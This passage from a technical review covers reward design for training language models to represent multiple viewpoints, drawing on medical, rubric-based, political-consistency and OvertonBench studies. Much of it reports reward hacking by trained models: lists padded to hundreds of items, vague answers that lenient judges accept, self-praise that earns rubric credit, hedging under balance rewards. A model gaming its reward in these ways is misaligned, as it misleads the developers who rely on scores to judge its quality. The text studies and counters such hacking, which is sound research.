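Fu and colleagues rewarded models for covering multiple viewpoints, but few others have. Most of the evidence about similar rewards comes from medicine, science and instruction following, where researchers have rewarded models for answers in a list or for meeting criteria on a checklist. These rewards use much the same arithmetic as a coverage reward, but experts can usually check the answers in these fields, which is harder with contested questions. The ways models exploit these rewards therefore probably carry over to contested questions better than the exact numbers do.

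### Lists of medical answers

Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, trained small open models to answer medical exam questions with a ranked list, much as a doctor considers several possible diagnoses. Each question had one reference answer. Apart from points for formatting, the simplest reward depended only on whether that answer was in the list:

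list reward = 1 if any item matches the reference answer, otherwise 0

Another version paid more for a correct answer near the top:

ranked reward = list reward ÷ position of the first correct item

The list reward is plain coverage with a single reference viewpoint. Neither version penalises anything that comes after the correct answer.

After training with the list reward, four of the six starting models wrote lists averaging more than 770 items, up from fewer than 20 before training. Another model, Qwen2.5 7B, averaged 6 items after training with a prompt that asked it to reason first, and 615 with a prompt that didn't. Much of this length was probably repetition. When the four models' lists contained the correct answer, its average position was between fourth and ninth. The hundreds of items after it didn't change the reward, so training didn't discourage long lists.

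Long lists also inflated the models' scores. After training, Qwen3 4B's lists contained the correct answer 71.6% of the time, up from 53.0%. Google's far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.5% with lists of about three items, which would be much more useful to a doctor than lists of 800.

The researchers also used an LLM judge to decide whether an item matched. When they simplified the judge's instructions, the model learned to write vague or grouped answers that the judge accepted. For the street question, "social, economic and environmental concerns" would be such an answer. The model's score under the full evaluation fell from 48.7% to 26.2%. Its lists were slightly shorter than those of the model trained with the full instructions (3.5 items instead of 4.5), so a check on length would have missed the problem.

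### A penalty for every extra item

To stop the long lists, Taveekitworachai and colleagues multiplied the reward by a factor that falls with each item:

length factor = 1 − λ × (number of items − 1), but never below 0

When λ is 0.3, a list of one item keeps its full reward, a list of two keeps 70% of it, and a list of five gets nothing.

| Starting model | Items, no penalty | Items, λ = 0.3 | Lists with a correct answer, no penalty | Lists with a correct answer, λ = 0.3 |
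|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 808 | 1.4 | 59.8% | 26.7% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 831 | 1.4 | 57.0% | 26.9% |
| m1 7B | 773 | 1.2 | 66.3% | 33.2% |
| AlphaMed 7B | 4.8 | 1.3 | 57.3% | 33.6% |

The penalty worked by nearly eliminating lists. It also shortened AlphaMed's lists, which had been a reasonable length. A milder penalty (λ = 0.1) wasn't much better. With the ranked reward, it cut Qwen2.5 7B's lists from 4.7 items to 1.5, and the share containing a correct answer fell from 55.0% to 36.0%. The model's accuracy on questions that asked for a single answer rose from 34.6% to 47.2%, so the penalty suits tasks where one answer is enough.

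A contested question needs more than one answer. Suppose a coverage reward for the street question used the same factor, and a policy listed only reference viewpoints. With λ at 0.3, the policy would score 0.20 for one viewpoint, 0.28 for two, 0.24 for three, 0.08 for four and 0 for all five. With λ at 0.1, listing all five would score highest. But on a question with ten reference viewpoints, listing five or six would score highest at that same setting, because the ideal length depends only on λ, not on the number of viewpoints the question has.

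### From a checklist to a reward

A rubric reward is a more general version of a coverage count. Each question has a list of criteria with weights, and an LLM judge decides whether the answer meets each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula, in which undesirable criteria have negative weights that count by their size:

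reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ sum of all weights

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important and optional ones, plus pitfalls, which cover common mistakes. An invented rubric for the street question could look like this:

| Criterion | Category | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions pedestrian safety, cleaner air, deliveries, limited mobility, displaced traffic (five separate criteria) | Essential | 2 each |
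| Explains how each effect it mentions would come about | Important | 4 |
| Presents a disputed effect as settled fact | Pitfall | −3 |
| Includes points with no bearing on the question | Pitfall | −3 |

The weights add up to 20. Suppose one answer mentions all five considerations in a clause each, along with ten irrelevant points. It earns 10 points for the mentions and 3 for avoiding false certainty, so its reward is 0.65. Another answer explains only three considerations, but explains them well and makes no mistakes. It earns 16 points, for a reward of 0.80. Plain coverage would have reversed the ranking, giving the first answer 1.0 and the second 0.6.

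This works only if the judge applies the last three rows correctly. A lenient judge might accept the clauses as explanations, overlook the irrelevant points, and so give the long list a perfect score.

### Gains that independent judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a policy earns this kind of undeserved credit. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model, as the judge. Every 25 steps, a panel of three frontier models regraded a sample of answers against the same rubrics. The researchers then took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

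With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. Testing GPT-4o-mini before training would have given little warning, because it wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria on the untrained model's answers. That figure has a different denominator and also leaves out the effect of training. The share also rose by about 25 points with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

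Most of the 53,447 wrong credits were of three types, and each has a counterpart in matching viewpoints:

- In 36.0%, the answer met only part of the criterion. An answer might mention disabled drivers when the criterion also requires disabled pedestrians.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied, or accepted a claim without the reason that the criterion required. The missing reasons, 16.6% of all cases, are the closest parallel to viewpoints that an answer mentions but doesn't develop.
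- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or just the right topic, for example any sentence about deliveries.

The stronger judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

Quality can fall while the training score rises. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers independently. On a medical benchmark not used for training, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell by about 22 points from its peak. Consistently stricter grading by Claude would explain lower scores, but not these declines. The late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit.

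These experiments don't show which of a judge's preferences a policy will discover first. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this by planting preferences, adding a bonus of 0.5 to the rubric score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise for itself. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start sooner when good answers already contained the feature. Broad answers to contested questions often contain lists, so a policy would probably discover a judge's preference for lists early.

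A planted preference could do a lot of damage. Training without one raised the score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Self-praise can also raise an answer's reward when no bonus for it was deliberately added. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that earned rubric credit by claiming to be correct. In one run, 41.2% of the groups, each containing eight answers to the same question, had full marks for every answer. In those groups, only other reward terms, such as a length penalty, can still affect training.

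### What the rubric leaves out

A better judge can't fix a rubric that rewards the wrong things. Mahmoud and colleagues had the frontier panel compare the final medical model trained with the stronger judge to the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

| Panel's rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Untrained | Trained |
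|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The probable cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false barely changed, so the extra errors seem to come from the larger number of claims.

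The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the judges were instructed to score a response listing many items with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with physician-written rubrics, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Those rubrics gave 22.5% of their weight to correctness and omissions, which may explain part of the difference.

A plain coverage reward scores only whether viewpoints are included, and OP-GRPO also has no term for accuracy or relevance. The medical result therefore suggests that coverage rewards could cause similar problems, although an extra viewpoint is less likely to be false than an extra medical claim.

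Rubric training sometimes works well. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes training a system that retrieves documents and writes an answer from them. Two judge models from different families, neither using the rubric, also rated the answers higher after training. One was the small model Mistral 7B, so this is weaker confirmation than a panel of frontier models would give.

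### Penalising one bias can strengthen another

Adding a length penalty in response to these results can create a new problem, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. Features that a reward model overvalues, such as length, confidence and agreement with the user, are often correlated. When one of them is no longer rewarded, training still pushes the score up, so it strengthens related features that the reward model still overvalues.

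In their main experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and a general-purpose reward model, and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four training runs at each penalty strength.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
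| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't fall, which suggests that the model hadn't simply lost knowledge. The extra confidence likely came from dropping hedges, which shortens an answer and also makes it sound more certain, and reward models tend to score certain-sounding answers higher.

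A coverage reward with a length penalty can favour listing viewpoints over explaining them. If the penalty is 0.05 per 100 words and the matcher accepts a bare mention, an answer that explains all five considerations in 80 words each earns 1 − 0.20, or 0.80. An answer that gives each of them 12 words earns 0.97. Even a list of twenty considerations at 12 words each earns 0.88, more than the answer that explains five.

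A length penalty might also favour one-sided answers, because leaving out the opposing view saves space. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, agreement with users didn't change significantly in the training experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues propose testing a corrected reward on the answers that a policy produces after optimising for it. They recommend comparing these with answers from a policy that used the original reward, measuring accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with a different starting model. They prove that such measurements can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, provided that researchers can measure true quality and track the right features. A shift to an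 unmeasured feature would still go unnoticed. For a coverage reward, it would be useful to also measure the number of items, the words per viewpoint, and coverage when the user has stated a belief.

### Comparing the countermeasures

No single countermeasure blocks every way of exploiting a coverage reward.

| Countermeasure | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | Padding and very long lists | Many viewpoints in a clause each, with reasons and qualifications missing |
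| Cap on items | Lists of hundreds | Irrelevant items below the cap, and several viewpoints packed into one item |
| Charge for unmatched items | Irrelevant considerations | Bare mentions, and vague items that the matcher accepts |
| Depth criteria for each viewpoint | Bare mentions, if the judge is strict | Stock explanations and longer answers |
| Separate judges | Errors that only the training judge makes | Errors that the judges share, and faults that a shared rubric leaves out |
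| Random omission of criteria | Reliance on a few generic criteria | Enumeration |

A cap on the number of items is cruder than a length penalty but may do less harm. In the medical study, a cap of 20 items would probably have kept most of the correct answers, since these usually came early. On contested questions, the cap has to be high enough for the question with the most viewpoints, so it does little to prevent irrelevant items on questions with fewer.

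A penalty for unmatched items targets those irrelevant points directly, but it also applies to valid answers that are missing from the reference set. Taveekitworachai and colleagues rescored 1,149 of their model's lists using a version of the questions to which experts had added valid answers. The original scoring had accepted 233 lists and rejected another 43 that contained an answer the experts considered valid. Reference sets for contested questions have similar gaps, so the penalty should be small, or a second judge should check whether an unmatched viewpoint is reasonable before the penalty applies.

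Depth criteria measure how well a response explains each viewpoint, which coverage criteria miss, but they depend on the judge detecting missing reasons, and judges often fail to do so. A criterion such as "explains why closures could make it harder for disabled drivers to reach a clinic" is harder to satisfy with a stock phrase than "explains the viewpoint well". Multiplying the coverage and depth scores, instead of adding them, would keep a long list of viewpoints from making up for poor explanations.

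Yang and colleagues propose randomly dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same subset for every answer in a group. This raised the independent judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4% in science, and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. Scores still fell after their peak, but less steeply. Dropping similar criteria together worked better, because otherwise a near-duplicate of a dropped criterion keeps rewarding the same behaviour. Applying this method to a reference set would reduce the reward for relying on one stock viewpoint, but it wouldn't discourage listing twenty considerations, because such a list covers almost any subset of the references.

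Adding a separate judge to the reward, one that grades accuracy and relevance without access to the reference set, can counterbalance the matcher. But the policy can learn to exploit that judge too, so at least one judge has to stay out of training. Yang and colleagues ran theirs only periodically because it cost 20 times as much as the training judge. These checks still showed when the answers had started to get worse, so developers can use them to decide when to stop training.

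## A training experiment that rewards equal treatment of opposing sides

A reward can also score how fairly an answer treats opposing sides, regardless of how many viewpoints it contains. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. They call the method Political Consistency Training (PCT).

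The experiment targets covert political bias, which means favouring one side through wording, emphasis or willingness to help, without stating an opinion. In the opening example, GPT-5.5 responds to matching requests to criticise Christianity and Islam. It lists ten kinds of harm it attributes to Christianity and its institutions. For Islam, it declines to make a "blanket attack" and blames particular governments, movements and interpretations. Either answer might be defensible alone, so readers can see the bias only by comparing them.

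### Paired prompts and a list of techniques

Phan and colleagues paired each of 50 topics associated with the left with one associated with the right to compare how a model treats opposing sides. The pairs include gun control and Second Amendment rights, Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, and labor unions and the Chamber of Commerce. The researchers prompt the model to describe each topic as good, as bad, as right and as wrong, using five wordings that range from "Argue that" to "Don't hold back!" This produces 1,000 pairs of answers.

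An LLM judge looks for differences within each pair with the help of a taxonomy of 38 techniques in seven categories. The categories are the selection of information, framing, word choice, the assignment of credit and blame, sourcing, deflection, and double standards of evidence. Three of the techniques are:

- **Undercutting by conjunction.** "The closures made the street safer, but shops lost customers" leaves a worse impression of the closures than the same facts in the opposite order.
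- **Uneven hedging.** The answer states one side's facts flatly and adds "arguably" or "it seems that" to the other side's.
- **Asymmetric skepticism.** The answer demands strong evidence for one side's claims and accepts the other side's at face value.

The results are two percentages, Sentiment Consistency and Helpfulness Consistency. For Sentiment Consistency, the judge reads both answers in a pair and rates their treatment of the two topics as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For Helpfulness Consistency, the judge rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. A helpful answer does what the user asked, with specific evidence or a persuasive presentation.

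The second measure has a misleading name, because it averages the helpfulness of all the answers, and only Sentiment Consistency compares the two sides. A model that helped fully with every left-wing topic and refused every right-wing one would score 50%, the same as a model that was partially helpful on everything.

### How an answer earns its reward

The training topics came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues. An LLM narrowed the list to about 500 topics with clear left and right positions in US or Western politics. Phan and colleagues then used about 1,000 prompts, half for each of two rewards.

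The first half asks for one direction, as in "Tell me how good Second Amendment rights are for self-defense". A judge scores the answer from 0 to 5, and a table converts the score into a reward:

| Judge's score | Typical answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Incoherent or off-topic | −4 |
| 1 | Refuses, or presents both sides without addressing the request | −2 |
| 2 | Attempts the task, but mostly hedges | −1 |
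| 3 | Addresses the request without specific evidence | −0.5 |
| 4 | Addresses it with specific evidence | 1 |
| 5 | Also acknowledges strong opposing views in a measured tone | 2 |

An answer that uses exaggerated language can score at most 4. Under GRPO, an answer with a reward of −0.5 still becomes more probable if the others in its group received lower rewards.

The other half of the prompts are open, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each topic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two reference answers, called anchors, playing a covert left-wing activist in one and a covert right-wing activist in the other. Both answers had to seem neutral and avoid incorrect claims. The judge rates the model's answer from 1 (as slanted as the left anchor) to 5 (as slanted as the right anchor), with 3 counting as balanced.

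The judge also gives these answers a helpfulness score. An answer scores 0 if it lists facts or perspectives without evaluating them. It scores 1 if it has some substance but ends with an empty conclusion such as "the debate continues", and 2 if it reaches a genuine conclusion supported by evidence. The reward for an open prompt is:

reward = balance reward × helpfulness reward

The balance reward is 4 points for a score at the midpoint, 2 points for a score one step to either side, and 1 point for a score at either end. The helpfulness reward is 0, 1 or 3 points.

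Neither reward compares answers about opposing topics during training. The model is supposed to become consistent because the judges apply the same standards to both sides.

### Hedging when scores are added or multiplied

Hedging is an effective way to exploit a balance score. A judge detects slant in an answer's choices of evidence, emphasis and wording, so an answer that says little gives the judge little to object to. Phan and colleagues therefore multiply balance by helpfulness instead of adding the two. Their own reward values show the difference:

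| Answer to an open prompt | Balance reward | Helpfulness reward | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with a genuine conclusion | 4 | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Somewhat slanted, with a genuine conclusion | 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Strongly slanted, with a genuine conclusion | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Balanced, with an empty conclusion | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Balanced, with no evaluation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

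A perfectly balanced answer with an empty conclusion earns a third of the maximum when the scores are multiplied and 71% when they are added. If the answer contains no evaluation at all, it earns nothing when the scores are multiplied and 57% when they are added.

Suppose GRPO samples four answers. Three reach a conclusion but are somewhat slanted, and the fourth is balanced but hedged. With multiplication, the rewards are 6, 6, 6 and 4, and the hedged answer gets an advantage of −1.73. With addition, all four get 5, so training doesn't discourage hedging.

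Multiplication doesn't always discourage hedging, however. If the first three answers are as slanted as the anchors, the rewards are 3, 3, 3 and 4, and the hedged answer has an advantage of +1.73. On a topic where the model can't yet reach a conclusion without a strong slant, PCT would reinforce hedging.

The multiplied reward comes from safety training at OpenAI. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, and used the method in GPT-5. A harmful answer therefore gets no reward even if it is useful, and a safe answer gets little if it is unhelpful.

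Experiments on mathematics and programming also show the danger of adding scores. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) added a reward for correct answers to an easier one, such as a reward for brevity, and some models learned to give short guesses. One model answered a question about remainders incorrectly in eight tokens. After training on the sum, Qwen3-4B solved 22.0% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 58.1% when brevity counted only for correct answers.

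Li and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that training will favour the easier reward if the formula treats both rewards alike and gives credit for either one alone. This holds whatever behaviour the model starts with. PCT's formula avoids this problem when the helpfulness reward is zero, because balance alone then gets no credit. But an answer with an empty conclusion still gets full credit for its balance.

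A stricter formula could require a minimum level of helpfulness before balance counts. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares this kind of threshold with multiplying rewards as ways to control answer length. Multiplying has the same effect as a threshold when the main reward is either 0 or 1, and works as a softer threshold when the main reward has many levels. In that setting, hard thresholds made training unstable and produced overly short answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, also recommends multiplication over what it calls the "additive trap".

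Phan and colleagues report no results for a version of PCT that adds the scores instead of multiplying them. The case for multiplying is strong, but it rests on the arithmetic and on experiments with other tasks. PCT also relies on an LLM judge to distinguish a genuine conclusion from one that only sounds decisive.

### Results

Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 for the reported scores. The outside test in the last row is the paired-prompt evaluation from Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025).

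| Measure | Before training | After training | Best of the other models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Helpfulness Consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% | 87.6% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Even-handedness on the outside test | 82% | 98% | 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

These are large gains from a small amount of training data, but a Sentiment Consistency of 61.5% still leaves a good deal of bias. If slight bias counts as half a point, the judge rated between 23% and 61.5% of the pairs as unbiased.

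Phan and colleagues also repeated the evaluation with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as judges. The trained model had the highest average of the two measures under all four judges. Its Sentiment Consistency ranged from 45.2% to 61.5%, but the lowest figure was still more than twice the untrained model's score from the same judge.

All four judges ranked the trained model first, but they did not agree on the order of the other models, although the paper says the ranking is the same under every judge. Among the six commercial and open models compared with the trained model, GPT-5.5 ranked itself first, while the other three judges each ranked it fourth. The six models' scores were close, so their order means little.

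All the judges use the same taxonomy and the same idea of helpfulness, so they share any faults in them. The test also resembles the training. Two of its five wordings begin "Tell me how", like the training prompts, and the training pipeline doesn't remove the test topics. But the improvement extends to unfamiliar wordings, with Sentiment Consistency rising from 20.2% to 60.5% on requests to "argue" a position.

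The outside test is better evidence because its prompts differ more from those used in training. But in Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded neutral but hadn't engaged with the request. If GPT-5.5 makes the same mistake, the 98% may be slightly too high.

Training also changed behaviour that the reward didn't target. One test uses a model's choices between pairs of outcomes to estimate how much it values the lives of people in different groups. On average, the values for other racial groups differed from the value for white people by a factor of about 38 before training and about 3 after. The model's choices between US policies also moved towards the centre, from −8.1 to −5.0 on an axis where Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 and Donald Trump is at +9.7.

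Phan and colleagues write that PCT makes the model's policy preferences more centrist. This shift doesn't fit well with the conclusion in the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Roundup* (2026) that training can reduce political bias "without changing what a model believes".

### Were the two shortcuts observed?

According to Phan and colleagues, a model trained on either half of the reward alone would learn a shortcut. If trained only for balance, it would hedge everything, and if trained only for helpfulness, it would argue uncritically for whatever position the user requests.

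They state this as a fact about training, but their text and tables give no scores for a model trained on just one half. In a newsletter summary, the Center for AI Safety's *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* describes the shortcuts only as things that AIs "could" do, so both are better treated as predictions than as results.

The prediction about hedging has some indirect support. Phan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the system prompt (standing instructions) that Anthropic uses in its chat interface to encourage even-handedness.

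| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without the system prompt | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Consistency | 39.3% | 50.8% |
| Helpfulness Consistency | 64.3% | 52.4% |
| Average | 51.8% | 51.6% |

The instructions made the answers treat the two sides more equally but lowered their helpfulness scores by almost the same amount. Part of that drop comes from following the instructions, because they tell the model to end a requested argument with opposing perspectives, and the helpfulness judge marks answers down for discussing such perspectives at length. The experiment shows that a prompt can raise one measure while lowering the other, but not that readers found the answers less useful.

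The older Claude 3 Opus had a similar pattern of scores without those instructions. Of the Claude models tested, it had the highest Sentiment Consistency (48.6%) and the lowest Helpfulness Consistency (24.4%). Rewarding only balance could push a model towards that combination.

A model that advocates uncritically should still score well on Sentiment Consistency if it treats both sides equally, because the judge's task is to find differences between the two answers in a pair. For example, a model that attacks Christianity and Islam with equal exaggeration treats them the same. Phan and colleagues predict a low score because each answer would be manipulative, but even the Center for AI Safety's summary describes the danger as manipulative arguments "for all subjects equally".

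A model can evidently commit fully to a requested argument and still score high on balance. When asked to argue for a position, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 99.5% for helpfulness and 71.0% for Sentiment Consistency, which is higher than the PCT model's 60.5%. Grok's Sentiment Consistency was only 18.0% on the looser request "Tell me how good (or bad) this is".

### When presenting both sides counts against an answer

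PCT and coverage rewards use different standards for a good answer. The helpfulness judge used in the evaluation counts "both-sidesing" as a failure, along with refusing and moralising. It also penalises answers that respond to a one-sided request with separate lists of pros and cons.

For a one-sided request, the disagreement is mostly about what the user wants. Someone who asks for the case for car-free streets may be preparing for a debate and not need the objections. An answer that develops the arguments about safety and cleaner air could earn a high PCT reward even though its coverage is only 0.4.

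Open requests bring out a deeper conflict. Three invented answers to "Tell me about car-free streets" show it, assuming that the judge considers all three balanced:

| Answer | Coverage | PCT reward, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Explains all five considerations and concludes that "the debate continues" | 1.0 | 4 |
| Weighs safety against deliveries, with evidence, and concludes that closures work best where shops have rear access | 0.4 | 12 |
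| Explains all five considerations and reaches the same qualified conclusion | 1.0 | 12 |

Coverage alone can't distinguish the first answer from the third, and PCT can't distinguish the second from the third. Developers who want the model to reach a conclusion could use both rewards to favour the third. Many who choose coverage don't want it to, so they may see the first answer's restraint as a virtue.

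Phan and colleagues regard that restraint as "verdict avoidance". Their judge accepts a qualified or many-sided conclusion, so the model needn't choose a winner, but it must still commit to some judgment. That requirement is questionable for disputes that depend on values. The human ratings that Movva and colleagues analysed suggest that many people prefer neutral answers on controversial topics, although the ratings don't show how people would react to a carefully qualified verdict.

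After PCT, the share of answers that volunteered opposing views on Anthropic's test rose slightly, from 39% to 43%, so the training didn't teach the model to suppress them. A likely reason is that the top helpfulness score requires some awareness of strong counterarguments. Phan and colleagues call volunteering opposing views a stylistic choice that is largely independent of political consistency. But their training isn't neutral on that choice, because it rewards a brief acknowledgement and penalises an even-handed survey.

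### Where the middle lies

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if the pair of anchors used for the balance reward is lopsided, the model will learn a lopsided idea of balance, so they checked four possible sources of anchors. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced pairs that differed enough to be usable 97.6% of the time, compared with 44.6% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also refused the role or leaned left in 1.9% of its right-wing anchors.

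The check measured whether the two anchors differed and leaned in the requested directions, but not whether they were equally far from the centre. A pair with a mild left anchor and a strong right anchor can therefore pass even though its midpoint leans right. Phan and colleagues suggest using anchors written and labelled by people as an improvement, but they haven't tried it.

Even with well-matched anchors, the midpoint may not be fair or accurate. Phan and colleagues reply that the method targets only the contested gap between left-wing and right-wing framings and does not affect consensus positions. The taxonomy also counts false balance as bias, so a judge can penalise it. But the formula gives its highest balance reward at the midpoint, and the penalty depends on a judge recognising when the evidence favours one side.

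They concede that the midpoint on a policy issue isn't necessarily the consensus position. They suggest that developers could instead aim for the views of a representative citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates before making recommendations. An earlier project simulated such an assembly with language models. The assembly's views would be a better-justified target than the midpoint, though a simulated assembly could have biases of its own.

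Some of the paired topics are close counterparts, such as MSNBC and Fox News. Others differ in kind, such as systemic racism and rugged individualism, or empathy and logic. Accurate answers about such topics should differ in their evidence and perhaps in their tone, and a judge could mistake those differences for bias, so a perfect score might not be desirable.

The topics and the taxonomy reflect US and Western politics. Phan and colleagues say that developers could adapt the method to other countries, including those with several parties, by changing the topics. Countries with several parties would also require a change to the scale, because a scale with two anchors has no obvious place for a third party that differs from both on another dimension.

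The training and tests also use single questions. Phan and colleagues note that a user might reveal a political opinion in passing and get less help many turns later, which their measures would miss. A score for single answers can't show what happens inside the model either. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) studied a model that gave neutral answers with several perspectives to all 84 of its test prompts. A probe of the model's internal activity still placed almost all of them on the Republican side of its dividing line.

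LLMs wrote the anchors, set the balance scores and judged the results. This avoided the cost of human labels for political slant, but it leaves open whether progressive and conservative readers would both consider the trained model's answers fair.

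## Studies asking people whether an answer represents them

A matcher may find a viewpoint in an answer even when the people who hold that viewpoint wouldn't recognise the answer's version as theirs. Poole-Dayan and colleagues first tried to measure coverage with entailment models, the kind that Fu and colleagues used for their main test. They dropped this method because the models failed on longer texts and on sentences with several claims, and they asked people instead in a study called OvertonBench.

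### How OvertonBench works

The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States, representative in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person answered three of 60 questions, so each question had about 60 participants. Fifteen questions are political, on topics such as tariffs and the death penalty. The other 45 concern values and everyday life, such as "Is piracy theft?" For each question, participants did three things:

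1. They wrote a short opinion of their own.
2. They read answers from eight language models and rated how well each one represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully).
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten opinions written by others.

A clustering algorithm, adapted from the opinion-mapping platform Polis, groups people who voted alike, and each group counts as one viewpoint. The algorithm compares two people only on statements that both voted on. It also determines the number of groups, which averaged 9.6 for the political questions and 7.1 for the others. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group rates it at least 4 on average.

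This differs slightly from the formal definition, under which most of the group must feel represented. If three members of a group give a 5 and two give a 1, most of them feel fully represented, but the average is 3.4, so the viewpoint doesn't count.

The method has a clear advantage over a list written by GPT-4, because participants supply the opinions and their votes determine how those opinions are grouped. On average, members approved of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. Part of that gap is expected, because the algorithm formed the groups from the same votes. A standard measure of how well the groups separate averaged 0.38 out of a maximum of 1, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues call moderate.

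### Viewpoints held by one person

Many of the groups are tiny. Poole-Dayan and colleagues published both the equal-weight and the prevalence-weighted coverage for the political questions, and the group sizes can be worked out from the two together. On the question about gay conversion therapy, the scores fit 61 participants in 13 groups, at least 11 of which had only one member (the author's calculation). One person's rating can therefore change an answer's coverage on that question by 0.08.

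On the death penalty question, DeepSeek R1's answer covered four of the nine groups and scored 0.44, but those groups had only four members in total. GPT-4.1's answer scored lower, at 0.33, although the three groups it covered had about 25 members.

Small groups also pass the threshold more easily by chance. Suppose the ratings of an answer are evenly divided among 2, 3, 4 and 5. Half of the one-person groups would count as covered, while a large group would average about 3.5 and fail. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that larger groups gave slightly higher ratings on average (a correlation of 0.25), so models don't generally serve small groups better, but the average ratings of the smallest groups are still noisy.

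### Coverage scores for eight models

Adjusted for question difficulty, the models' average coverage ranged from 0.35 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to about 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Both scores are more than twice the 0.169 for covering one viewpoint per question. Only Gemma differed clearly from the average, so the order of the other seven means little.

The results also depended on the topic. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on the political questions (0.36) but was below average on the other questions, while DeepSeek V3 had the lowest coverage on the political questions (0.22) and the highest on the rest (0.49). In an earlier version of the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 100 participants and 30 questions, o4-mini ranked first.

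If a viewpoint counts as covered whenever any of the eight answers covers it, the score rises to 0.687. A single answer that merged all eight wouldn't necessarily score as high, because someone who felt well represented by an answer that took their side might give a lower rating to one that also presented the opposing side. Counting this way also means that each one-person group has eight chances to record a rating of 4 or 5.

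In one example from Poole-Dayan and colleagues, about whether the government should limit carbon emissions, 49 people wanted strict rules, 8 opposed regulation, and 3 wanted rules that take economic costs into account. o4-mini's answer argued for strict rules and covered only the group of 49. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick recommended "a balanced approach" and covered only the group of 3. A compromise is itself a position, and people on either side may not feel represented by it.

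The example also gives a perfect score to a hypothetical answer that describes all three positions ("Some argue for strict rules..."). That score is an assumption, because no participant rated the answer. Most coverage rewards rest on the same assumption.

### Coverage and perceived slant

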